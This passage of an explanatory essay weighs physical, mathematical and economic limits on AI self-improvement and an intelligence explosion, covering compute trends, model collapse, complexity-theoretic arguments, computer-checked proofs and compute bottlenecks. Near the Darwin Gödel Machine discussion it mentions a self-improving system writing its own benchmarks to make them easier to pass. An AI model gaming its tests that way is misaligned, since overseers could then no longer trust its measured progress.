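Limits can also apply to how fast AI improves, and here the resources of actual data centres matter more than the Sun. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Anbar Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) examines when such limits guarantee that capability can't reach infinity in finite time. In its model, the rate of improvement depends on computing power, data, energy and money. As in the growth equation, capability can reach infinity at a finite date only if this rate rises faster than in proportion to capability itself.

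The physical part of the framework puts an upper bound on the rate. A data centre has a fixed supply of electricity, some of which goes on cooling. Landauer's limit caps the number of bits that the remaining power can erase each second, while memory and network connections cap the amount of data that the chips can exchange. If these caps mean that capability can't improve faster than some rate a(I), the time needed to get from I₀ to infinity is at least:

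∫ dI / a(I), taken from I₀ to infinity

When this integral is infinite, a mathematical singularity is impossible. In the simplest case, the maximum rate is constant, so capability grows at most linearly and each further unit takes at least a fixed amount of time, however capable the system becomes.

A limit on electricity limits the number of operations, but it guarantees a limit on the speed of improvement only if the amount each operation can contribute is also limited. Better algorithms raise that amount, and the case for a software-only explosion is that AI will keep finding them. The equation in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* allows for this with a separate term for algorithmic efficiency, which can rise with capability.

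The thermodynamic cap is also extremely loose. A one-gigawatt data centre running at Landauer's limit could repeat Grok 4's training run about 60 times a second. The same data centre using today's chips at their peak efficiency would take about 14 hours to do it once. Power supply, cooling and bandwidth restrict companies long before thermodynamics does, but companies can build more of all three. The limits of one data centre therefore don't cap a company that opens a larger one next year, unless a government or the company itself enforces a cap. Anbar Jafari and colleagues propose power caps for that purpose.

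The theorems also assume that capability and resources change smoothly, which leaves sudden jumps for future work. They also need a scale for capability, and the recommended one measures how far a model's errors have fallen towards an irreducible minimum. A model that reached the minimum on every task would have a finite score, so capability on this scale could never become infinite under any laws of physics. A superintelligence might score only slightly higher than a very good human-level system. The theorems are therefore more useful for ruling out a mathematical singularity than for ruling out superintelligence.

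### When training compute could slow down

Supplies of chips, electricity and money affect when superintelligent AI could arrive, but they are weak evidence of how capable AI could eventually become. The compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and several sources of that growth are running out.

Training runs have grown about 1.4 times longer each year, but this growth has a limit. Epoch AI calculates that runs longer than about nine months don't make sense, because a company that started later could use better chips and algorithms and overtake the longer run. A simple calculation gives roughly the same answer. If chips and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate g, a run that lasts T years starts with technology only e^(−gT) times as good as what is available when it ends. Its effective size is therefore proportional to T · e^(−gT),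 which is largest when T is 1/g. If algorithms improve threefold a year and chips 1.35-fold, g is 1.4 and the best length is 8.6 months.

On current trends, companies will reach this limit around May 2027, with a 90 percent interval of August 2025 to September 2029. Longer training runs have supplied between a fifth and a third of past growth in training compute, depending on the period, so without them growth would fall from fivefold to between three- and fourfold a year. Companies could make up the difference by using more chips at once. But if AI made algorithms improve faster, the best length for a training run would shrink, to less than five months if algorithms improved tenfold a year.

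Leading AI companies will find it harder to use more chips at once as they take up more of the world's supply. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but these are not statistically significant and may only reflect a gap between generations of chips. OpenAI and Anthropic have grown faster than the industry by increasing their share. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the two companies together probably had 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they started with 20 percent and quadrupled their compute each year while the world's total tripled, they would have about 80 percent within five years. After that, they could grow only as fast as the total.

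Money would then become the main constraint. Spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 percent of world output. To sustain fourfold growth without taking a larger share, the industry would have to more than double its spending every year, even with better chips. Doubling every year from $1 trillion in 2027 would bring spending to $16 trillion in 2031, about a seventh of current world output. Epoch AI concludes that this could happen only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth. In June 2026, the largest cloud companies' investment was already on course to exceed their operating cash flow by the end of the year.

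The leading companies' spending has shown little sign of slowing so far. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's plans, however, imply a modest slowdown. The company expects its data centres to reach a capacity in the "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, its power supply will have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2025, compared with threefold before.

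Epoch AI doesn't expect AI progress to hit a wall when compute growth slows, since companies could still buy better chips every year and improve their algorithms. How much a slowdown would delay a given level of AI depends on how fast the algorithms improve. Suppose that some milestone needs 100,000 times as much effective compute as today's best models had:

| Growth in training compute | Wait if algorithmic efficiency triples yearly | Wait if it grows tenfold yearly |
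|---|---|---|
| Fivefold a year, as since 2020 | 4.3 years | 2.9 years |
| Threefold a year, like the world's total in 2025 | 5.2 years | 3.4 years |
| 1.49-fold a year, from better chips alone | 7.7 years | 4.3 years |

The table treats algorithmic progress as independent of compute. If researchers need ever more compute for their experiments, slower compute growth would slow algorithmic progress too, and the waits in the lower rows would be longer.

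Such a slowdown would matter most for forecasts for the 2030s. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so most of the computing power that companies will use in 2027 already exists or is under construction. Physical limits therefore give little reason to doubt that a SAR could arrive that year. METR's simpler model, whose median is late 2032, relies on compute growing through years when the leading companies may no longer be able to grow faster than the chip industry.

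## What theorems and model architecture say about self-improvement

Several researchers argue that mathematics, or the way language models work, makes it impossible for these models to improve on themselves. If they are right, more computing power would not lead to superintelligence, and the returns ratio would hardly matter, because AI would never take over the research. But some of these arguments do not apply to the AI that companies are building.

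### A model trained on its own output

Zenil (2026), in *On Solomonoff Induction in Large Language Models and the Limits of Self-Improving*, considers a language model that learns only from text written by its predecessor. Developers train a language model to give high probability to the words that actually come next in its training text. If an older model, Q, wrote that text, the average loss of its successor, R, is:

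H(Q) + D(Q‖R)

H(Q) measures how unpredictable the old model's text is and does not depend on the successor. D(Q‖R) measures how far the successor's probabilities differ from the old model's, and it is zero only when they are identical. The best possible successor is therefore an exact copy. Extra computing power can make the copy more accurate but not more capable than the original.

In practice, a model trained on another model's output never copies it exactly, and there is no particular reason to expect the errors to be improvements. If a fact appears in one document in a million, and the old model writes a million documents for its successor, there is a 37 percent chance that none of them contains the fact. A successor trained only on those documents would then have no source for it. Researchers call the loss and distortion that can build up over generations of such training "model collapse".

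How quickly diversity is lost depends on how much text each generation trains on. A simple measure of a model's diversity is the chance that two random samples from it differ. If each generation learns from N independent samples, that chance is multiplied on average by 1 − 1/N per generation. Losing half the diversity therefore takes about 700 generations with 1,000 samples per generation, and about 700 billion with a trillion. Random sampling by itself is a minor problem for a company with very large training sets, although very rare items can still disappear and real training adds other kinds of error.

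Data from outside the loop can correct the errors. Let P be the distribution of accurate outside data, and let α be its share of the training mixture. In Zenil's simplest model, the next generation is:

Q(next) = α · P + (1 − α) · Q

Subtracting P from both sides shows that each round multiplies the remaining error by 1 − α. The share of outside data can shrink over time without the error surviving, as long as it doesn't shrink too fast:

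| Share of outside data in successive rounds | Error left after nine rounds | Error left in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 1/10 every time | 39% | None |
| 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on | 10% | None |
| 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on | 55% | 50% |

If successive rounds correct 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of the remaining error, the fraction left is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4, or 1/4, and it keeps falling towards zero as the pattern continues. If they correct 1/4, 1/9 and 1/16, the fraction left is 3/4 × 8/9 × 15/16, or 0.625, and it never falls below a half. Whether the error approaches zero depends on the sum of the shares over all rounds, not on the share in any one round. The first sum, 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on, eventually exceeds any number, while the second, 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 and so on, never reaches 0.65.

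However, P is the ideal in this formula. If P is human writing, a model with no error would write exactly as people do, which is not superintelligence. To go further, AI needs a way to tell which of its outputs are better than human ones.

### Where an outside test comes in

A result from information theory, the data-processing inequality, can seem to make that impossible. If Y carries information about X, and a computer produces Z from Y alone, then:

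I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

The mutual information I(X;Y) measures how much knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. Software that sharpens a photograph can't recover a number plate that the camera didn't record. Similarly, a model can't learn new facts about the world by rereading its own output.

But the inequality doesn't account for how much computation it takes to work something out. The digits of a large number fully determine its prime factors, so finding the factors adds no information in the inequality's sense, even if it takes a supercomputer years. Much of mathematics is similar, because a proof derives only what the axioms already imply. A system could become far better than people at such work without violating the inequality. A system that runs experiments also gets new data, so it is no longer working from Y alone.

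An earlier version of Zenil's paper made much stronger claims. It called a lasting minimum share of outside data a "permanent necessity" and described the idea of indefinite self-improvement as mathematically unsound under current training methods. It also claimed that Zenil's preferred alternative, a search for short programs that could have produced the data, would escape the data-processing inequality. The current version withdraws the claims about the minimum share and the data-processing inequality. In the second row of the table, the outside share and the error both fall to zero, which is a counterexample to the minimum-share claim.

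The current version also makes clear that the result does not cover systems in which something other than the model decides what counts as success. For example, a model might time its code on a trusted benchmark, send its proofs to a proof checker, run experiments or play a game with fixed rules. Zenil does not regard such systems as closed, even if a machine wrote all their training text.

Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem once in ten attempts. If it makes twenty attempts at each problem, at least one is correct about 88 percent of the time. A checker throws away the wrong attempts, and the developers train the next model on the rest. All of the training text is synthetic, so α is zero, yet the next model learns from better answers than the old model typically produces.

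Zenil tested the idea on a program that had to work out 48 hidden rules, each of which generated a sequence of ones and zeros. The program saw eight digits and then went through fourteen rounds of updating. When it added its own predictions to its evidence, it predicted later digits with 54 percent accuracy, barely better than chance. When each round supplied one true digit at a random position, accuracy reached 99 percent, and when the program chose which digit to ask for, it reached 100 percent. The design made failure almost inevitable in the first case, because the program never received another fact about the hidden rule. The more instructive result is that the program's theories fitted its accepted evidence perfectly in all three cases, so a perfect fit did not show that it was making progress.

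AI research at a company is not closed in this way, because researchers, human or artificial, can train a model with a new method and measure its loss on text it has never seen, or time a new kernel on a chip. Software efficiency, the A in the growth equation, is among the easier things to test from outside. Zenil's result would apply to a company that let its models write their own training data and grade their own work with no other check, but it does not otherwise undermine the software feedback loop.

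Zenil nevertheless maintains in his subtitle that the singularity is "not near" without what he calls symbolic model synthesis, which means building and testing explicit programs, equations or causal models. He defines this by what a system does rather than how engineers build it, so an ordinary language model that writes a program, runs it and revises it after a failure would count. Agents already do this for software. Whether they can do it across enough fields is still in dispute, and the paper derives neither a date nor a probability for that.

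### What 26 models showed

Zenil also reports measurements on real language models related to Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction that considers every program that could have produced the data so far and gives shorter programs more weight. No computer can carry it out exactly, but some researchers have argued that language models approximate it, which would give them a very general way of finding the rules behind their data.

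The test ran a miniature version of the ideal method, covering 177,591 simple rules, on sequences of the digits 0, 1 and 2. The baseline was a crude predictor that only counts how often each digit has appeared. If a mixture of predictors gives this counter a weight of one-tenth, it assigns every sequence at least a tenth of the probability the counter assigns. The mixture can therefore never fall more than log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits, behind the counter.

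On its worst sequence, each of the 26 models fell further behind than that within 24 digits. The best trailed by 4.5 bits, the median by 36.5 and the worst by 128. A gap of 36.5 bits means the model gave the sequence a probability about 100 billion times lower than simple counting did. On sequences of up to 256 digits, the gap levelled off for the three models closest to the limit but kept growing for three others.

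This is good evidence that these models do not predict digits in the ideal way, but weak evidence about self-improvement, because nobody asked the models to improve anything. The test used only their probabilities for the next digit, so they had no chance to reason in words or run code. The models were also small, with 0.8 billion to 35 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), far fewer than the largest models have.

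It is unclear whether larger models would come closer to the ideal. On a related measure, larger models were closer to it in one family and further from it in another, and part of this pattern disappeared when a space separated the digits. Zenil concludes that the data do not establish an effect of size in either direction. The further training that turns a raw model into an assistant or a reasoning model made little difference in the two families where he could compare models with and without it.

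A side result may matter more for self-improvement. Models' departures from the ideal had a correlation of 0.47 between models from the same family, compared with 0.29 between models from different families. Zenil calls this result exploratory because he chose the test after a related one had found nothing. If it holds up, a model would be a poor judge of work by other models in its family, since it would tend to miss the same errors. That would be an obstacle in fields where success has no clear test and companies use one model to grade another.

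### Errors that compound

The computer scientist Yann LeCun popularised another argument, which starts from the fact that language models produce one word (strictly, one token) at a time and use each word to help predict the next. Suppose each word has a 99 percent chance of being right and a single wrong word ruins the answer. The chance of getting 500 words right is then 0.99 to the power of 500, or about 0.7 percent. If models worked this way, they could never do long pieces of research.

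The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that a model can't correct its mistakes. A model that noticed and fixed 99 percent of them would have an effective error rate of one word in 10,000, and would finish the same 500 words with no remaining errors 95 percent of the time. An outside checker helps even if the model fixes nothing. If the model makes a thousand complete attempts, each with a 0.7 percent chance of success, there is an over 99 percent chance that at least one is correct, and the checker can pick it out.

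Even if a model never corrects its mistakes, compounding errors don't set a fixed limit on the length of task it can complete. At an error rate of 1 percent per word, a model has an even chance of writing 69 words without a mistake, and at 0.01 percent, about 6,900. The longest feasible task is inversely proportional to the error rate, so falling error rates are one possible explanation for the growth in METR's time horizons.

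Early experiments on how well models repair their own mistakes were discouraging. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) cites a 2023 method in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answers, with gains that levelled off after a few rounds. It also cites 2024 work in which models without outside feedback often failed to correct their reasoning and sometimes made it worse. These findings support a narrower version of the argument, about models that have nothing to check their work against. A coding agent, by contrast, can run its program and read the error message.

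### A theorem about learning to be human

Van Rooij, Guest, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) claim to have formally proved, in *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science*, that creating AI with human-like or human-level cognition is computationally intractable. A problem is intractable if the time needed to solve it grows so fast with its size that faster computers hardly help. They conclude that any AI systems built in the near future are "at best decoys".

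The theorem by van Rooij and colleagues is about a learner that sees examples of situations, each paired with what a person did. The learner must find a program, below a certain length, that picks fitting behaviour noticeably more often than chance. To prove that no learner can do this quickly, they start from a problem that is intractable under standard assumptions. The problem gives inputs paired with yes-or-no answers, and guarantees that either some short program predicts every answer or no short program does appreciably better than guessing. The task is to determine which is true. A learner that quickly found a better-than-chance program whenever one existed, for any source of examples, could be used to solve this problem quickly, so under those assumptions no such learner exists.

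Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that the weakness is in the words "any source of examples". The proof allows almost any source that a computer can sample efficiently, including one whose answers come from a cryptographic hash, a function designed to look random. Human behaviour is one particular source, and it has a great deal of structure. For example, the moves of human chess players follow the rules of chess. A learner could therefore fail on the hash and still do well on human behaviour.

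Guerzhoy replaces "human-like cognition" in the proof with the recognition of photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would also imply that learning to classify ImageNet is intractable, but neural networks learned to do it in 2012. A similar substitution would imply that learning to tell dark images from bright ones is intractable.

The theorem does show that no fast method can learn everything, which computer scientists have known in some form since the 1980s. Learning methods succeed because they suit certain kinds of data, as convolutional neural networks suit photographs. To repair the proof, someone would have to define human-like behaviour mathematically and show that no fast method can learn it.

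One possible way to repair the argument is to point out that people can follow algorithms, including some whose outputs look random. Guerzhoy answers that people can hold very little in their heads and usually need pen and paper to do this, and that learning may become much easier if the training data include the written steps. Predicting messages that a person encrypts with a secret random key is certainly impossible, but an AI's failure to do so is not interesting.

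Guerzhoy doesn't prove that human behaviour is learnable, so the mathematical question remains open. Even if the proof were repaired, it would be a limited argument against the possibility of superintelligence, which has to do intellectual work better than people, not reproduce their behaviour.

### Minds, brains and complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith reach a similar conclusion from the nature of the brain. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, sets out the argument of their book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. They argue that the brain is a complex system, roughly one whose behaviour depends on its whole history and does not settle into stable averages, and that no mathematical model can predict such a system accurately. They also hold that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human brain and its cognition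 in software. Since an emulation needs an accurate model, they conclude that human-level AI and anything beyond it are impossible.

The conclusion would follow if both premises were true. Rapaport objects that Landgrebe and Smith show only that the brain does not fit any known type of mathematical model, when they would have to show that no other type could exist. He also says that the experts they cite on complex systems disagree with them and describe such systems as algorithmic.

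The claim about emulation is weaker still. Rapaport distinguishes emulating a system, which means reproducing its inner workings step by step, from simulating it, which means getting the same results by any method. Most AI researchers want only the results. Since human abilities vary, AI would only need to perform somewhere within the human range, not match a particular person. It also wouldn't need to be perfect. Landgrebe and Smith ask for self-driving cars as reliable as a mathematical proof, but human drivers are far less reliable than that, and a car that had fewer serious accidents than human drivers would be an improvement.

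Engineers can also build things whose behaviour they can't predict. AI companies train language models without being able to calculate in advance what the models will write. Landgrebe and Smith argued that AI could not master language because "there is no distribution from which one could sample adequate training material". Companies have since trained models on large samples of text, and those models hold long conversations on almost any subject. If a defender replied that this is not real mastery of language, the argument would no longer rule out machines that outperform people, and so would not support the claim in the book's title.

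### Must a self-improving system understand itself?

Zhang and colleagues claim only that self-made superintelligence may lie beyond a threshold that language models have yet to reach, not that it is impossible. They take the idea from the mathematician John von Neumann, who suggested that machines below some critical level of complexity could build only machines simpler than themselves, while those above it could build machines at least as complex as themselves. He also found that a self-reproducing machine needs a working part and a description of itself.

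Kleene's second recursion theorem, a classic result about computation, guarantees that programs can have such descriptions. For any computable procedure F that takes a program and an input, there is a program e that satisfies:

e(y) = F(e, y) for every input y

The program e behaves as if it had access to its own complete code. Zhang and colleagues use the theorem to construct a program that simulates itself, tests changes and rewrites itself. They prove that this program is equivalent, in a defined sense, to computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design that rewrites its own code once it has proved that the change will help. They also prove that no general procedure can decide whether a modification is an improvement.

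Zhang and colleagues argue that existing language models have only "quasi-introspection". The models can monitor some of what they do, but no evidence shows that they have full access to their own workings or the authority to change them. That may well be true, but how much it matters depends on whether self-improvement needs such access, and Zhang and colleagues call introspection only a "candidate necessary condition". They add that their conclusion about current models is an assessment of the architecture and doesn't follow from Kleene's theorem alone.

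There are good reasons to doubt that the condition is necessary for an intelligence explosion. Human researchers have made language models much better without knowing what most of the parameters mean or having any access to the workings of their own brains. They propose a change, train a model and measure the result. AI agents inside a company could do the same, since the training code is ordinary text that they can read and edit. The result about undecidable improvements has the same limitation as the theorem of van Rooij and colleagues. No procedure handles every possible modification, but a company only needs to test the ones it is considering.

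Zhang and colleagues also count dependence on outside tests as a sign that current systems fall short. Their example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that rewrites the code around a language model and keeps versions that do well on external benchmarks. On Zenil's analysis, the changes are improvements because those benchmarks select them. A system without them would be more self-contained, but there would be less reason to expect it to improve. People wrote these benchmarks, and the remaining concern is that a system that wrote its own could make them easier to pass.

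### Proofs and puzzles in 2026

Mathematics offers an unusually clean form of outside correction. When a proof is written in the language Lean, a computer checks every step and rejects any that doesn't follow. On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers (*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Understanding AI, November 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and Lean's community certified it the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026).

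If errors simply compounded, one uncorrected error per million lines would leave about a one in 24 million chance of getting all 17 million lines of such a proof right.

Like the Riemann hypothesis result, OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow was checked by computer. The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (November 2026) reported that the startup Physical Superintelligence had proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about quantum computing, on the third day of a run. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (December 2026), an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in topology, that month, with the main result written in Lean.

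Nobody had published these proofs, so the models can't have copied them from human writing. The results are hard to reconcile with any argument that language models must stay below the best human experts because they can only rearrange what people already know. They fit Zenil's current position well, because a checker supplied the correction that is missing from the closed loop he describes.

These proofs are not examples of a system improving itself, because a new proof doesn't make a model more capable unless somebody trains the model on it. People also chose the problems and did some of the work. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". A proof checker can confirm that a proof is valid, but not that the theorem was worth proving or that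 its formal statement captures what people meant.

The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark puts a player into unfamiliar interactive puzzles without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules by acting and watching what happens. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that when the ARC Prize Foundation launched the benchmark in March 2026, people could solve every puzzle and the leading models scored under 1 percent. Results like that had encouraged the view that language models fail at anything unlike their training data.

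By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100 percent on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3 percent on the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026) that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 79 percent on the standard setup. If the architecture of language models limits performance on this kind of task, the limit is higher than the March scores suggested. Astra's gap of almost 30 points between the two setups also shows how much scores depend on the software around a model, which arguments about the model alone leave out.

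The scores do not show where the improvement came from. Companies may have trained their models on similar puzzles, in which case part of the gain is specific to the test. The puzzles also provide immediate feedback on each attempt, as the proof checker does. AI research has outside tests too, but many of them are far slower.

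## Whether computing power and research time would hold back automated research

AI could supply almost unlimited thinking without supplying more of the chips and time that experiments take. A company with a million AI researchers might advance little faster than it does today if experiments limit progress, or enormously faster if better thinking can make up for scarce experiments.

### How far thinking can replace experiments

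Economists describe this kind of trade-off with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution. Let K be experiment compute, L the labour of human and AI researchers, and γ the weight on compute, a number between 0 and 1. Research output, F, is then:

F = [γ · K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) · L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. When σ is 0, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. When σ is 1, the formula becomes K^γ · L^(1−γ).

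Suppose that compute and labour have equal weights, and that AI multiplies labour by 100 while compute stays the same:

| σ | Research output with 100 times the labour | Research output with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30-fold | No limit |
| 1 | 10-fold | No limit |
| 0.83 | 6-fold | 32-fold |
| 0.7 | Just under 4-fold | 5-fold |
| 0.5 | 2-fold | 2-fold |
| 0 | No change | No change |

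At σ = 2, for example, research output is (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 10)², or about 30. At σ = 0.5, it is 1/(0.5 + 0.005), or 1.98, and even infinite labour would only remove the 0.005, raising output to 2. Whenever σ is below 1, fixed compute puts a ceiling on research output. This ceiling rises steeply as σ approaches 1, reaching about 1,000 times the initial output at σ = 0.91.

A ceiling matters because ideas keep getting harder to find. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put this production function into the growth equation and work out when AI that can replace every human researcher would set off an explosion on a fixed stock of chips. Translated into λ and β, their conditions are:

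| σ | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | λ/β is above 1 |
| Exactly 1 | (1−γ) · λ/β is above 1 |
| Below 1 | β is below 0, so ideas get easier to find |

Whitfill and Wu consider the last condition fairly implausible because it would let human researchers cause an explosion without help from AI. If they are right, whether an explosion occurs depends on the returns ratio only when σ is at least 1.

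### One data set, two answers

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from what AI companies buy. A company trying to limit its costs uses more of whatever becomes cheaper, and σ measures how strongly it responds. If the price of compute halves relative to wages, compute per employee grows by a factor of 2^σ, so it rises sixfold at σ = 2.58 and stays the same at σ = 0.

They gathered 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, covering headcount, wages, computing power and the cost of renting chips. They estimated σ in two ways. The baseline treats all research compute alike. The alternative assumes that researchers need experiments close in scale to the company's largest training runs, so it uses research compute divided by training compute as the input.

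| Data used | σ, all research compute | σ, frontier-scale experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

The main estimate of σ is −0.10. Negative values are impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The same companies therefore seem able to replace compute with thinking either very easily or not at all, depending on the estimate.

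The reason is that compute became cheaper, while frontier-scale experiments became more expensive because training runs grew faster than chip prices fell. Wages made up a shrinking share of the companies' costs. In the baseline, this means that when compute became cheaper, companies bought so much more that its share of their spending rose, as it would if compute could easily stand in for labour. But if companies spend a growing share of their money on something that is getting more expensive, as frontier-scale experiments were, they probably have no good replacement for it.

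Neither estimate is strong. The baseline estimate of σ fell below 1 when Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently, although the margin of error includes 1. The alternative estimate has a more basic problem, because Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute and assumed that it was always one-third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of frontier-scale experiments the same for every company in every year, and they warn that it could make the estimate badly wrong.

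They also point out that if the baseline were correct, accounting for training compute should not have changed the answer. This is some evidence against the baseline, but less than it seems. They calculated research compute from training compute, so the added variable is already part of the quantity the regression is meant to explain. That also makes the alternative's very close fit to the data partly automatic.

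### The argument over the ceiling

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argues that a bottleneck is the natural assumption, because inputs in the rest of the economy are often hard to substitute for one another. One study of American manufacturing estimated the elasticity of substitution (σ) between labour and capital at 0.7. Epoch AI says that with this value, a software-only explosion would stop before efficiency had improved tenfold.

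In the production function, with equal weights and σ at 0.7, a 1 percent increase in labour at first raises research output by 0.5 percent, but by only 0.27 percent once labour has grown tenfold. Progress keeps accelerating only while λ/β multiplied by the percentage gain in output from 1 percent more labour is above 1. Even if λ/β were 3.5, the top of Epoch AI's own range of estimates, acceleration would end after efficiency had risen about 8.5-fold.

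Epoch AI also observes that, of the software fields it has studied, AI has had the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest progress, each about three- to fourfold a year. This suggests that experiments matter, but it can't show how well thinking could replace experiments.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) replies that manufacturing data are a poor guide to AI research. Economists typically estimate σ where the ratio of labour to capital varies about twofold, whereas an explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. The estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making workers smarter or faster. In a survey that Forethought cites, eight AI researchers estimated how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. Their median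 guess was six times faster. This is only a guess by eight people, but it concerns improvements in researchers' ability, which manufacturing data can't capture.

Forethought also argues that low values of σ have implausible consequences. If σ were 0.7, even an unlimited number of superintelligent researchers could make progress only about five times faster than today. Forethought doubts that the ceiling could be below tenfold, because these researchers could design better experiments, run them on smaller models, stop the unpromising ones early and remove waste from every program the company uses. Its best guess is that σ is between 0.83 and 1. The exact value within that range matters little at first but much more as the amount of labour grows. With a thousand times the labour, research output rises 10-fold if σ is 0.83 and 32-fold if it is 1. With 100,000 times the labour, output rises 20-fold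 if σ is 0.83 and 316-fold if it is 1.

Forethought's most important reply is that better algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs. When efficiency doubles, a company can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability, as well as twice as many AI researchers. If both inputs double, research output doubles whatever σ is, and the condition for an explosion is again that λ/β is above 1.

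This reply fails if researchers need frontier-scale experiments. Better algorithms also make the company's largest models more capable, so an experiment near the frontier still takes the same share of its chips. The dispute is therefore largely about whether discoveries made on small models also work on large ones. Forethought notes that the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell over a decade, because training runs grew much faster than the total supply of AI chips. If algorithmic progress required such experiments, it should have slowed, but Forethought sees no sign that it did.

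That is better evidence than an analogy with factories, but it depends on knowing how fast algorithms improved. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, consider the evidence for a constant rate of software progress quite weak. They also show that compute could prevent an explosion even without a ceiling. At σ = 1, whether an explosion occurs depends on labour's weight, which they estimate from spending. AI companies spend roughly two-thirds of their research budgets on compute, so labour's weight is about one-third and λ/β would have to be above 3 for an explosion. Their figures for OpenAI imply a ratio of about 0.96. Multiplying by labour's weight reduces this to 0.32, and an explosion would require more than 1.

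Forethought, by contrast, considers the returns well above the level needed for an explosion if σ is 1. Part of the difference is that Davidson and Houlden's median estimate of 1.2, which also allows for scarce compute, includes the gains from AI becoming smarter as well as more numerous. Ho and Whitfill agree that this could matter a lot but see little data on how much extra intelligence helps research.

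Both sides are less certain than their arguments might suggest. Forethought gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that effective training compute could rise 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware. Whitfill co-wrote both of the calculations that point to a bottleneck, as well as METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), which lists shortages of experiments, data and computing power among the reasons an acceleration might fizzle out. But it says that the evidence is not overwhelming for any of them and that a long, rapid acceleration remains possible.

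### The time each improvement takes

Some experiments have to finish before others can begin, so adding researchers doesn't remove the need to wait for results. Ho and Whitfill point out that the usual growth equation has no hard limit on how much research can happen at once, so it implies that a company with unlimited researchers would make unlimited progress almost immediately.

The philosopher Toby Ord examines what such delays do to an intelligence explosion in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. He begins with the case that has no delays, in which capability A grows at a rate f(A) that depends only on its current level. The time needed to go from A₀ to infinity is the same kind of integral that Anbar Jafari and colleagues apply to data centres:

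t* = ∫ dA / f(A), taken from A₀ to infinity

Each small gain dA takes dA/f(A) of time, and the model has a mathematical singularity if these times add up to a finite total. Three examples show how it works:

| Growth rate f(A) | Time taken | Singularity? |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.3 units from 10 to 100, and 2.3 for every further tenfold gain | No |
| A · log A | 0.69 units from 10 to 100, 0.69 from 100 to 10,000, and 0.69 from 10,000 to 100 million | No |
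| A² | 0.1 units from 10 to infinity | Yes |

The middle row shows accelerating growth without a singularity, in which A is squared over each period of equal length. Ord thinks this could happen if each researcher's productivity rose with the logarithm of the number of researchers, though a little duplicated work would prevent it. Kurzweil, who popularised the word "singularity", preferred this form of growth and doubted that a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

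AI capability is much more likely to stay finite in a growth model that includes the time each generation takes. A company has to design, train and test each new system before that system can help build the next one. If every generation takes at least a week, at most 52 fit into a year. Each adds a finite amount, so capability can't reach infinity by the end of the year, however large the gains become.

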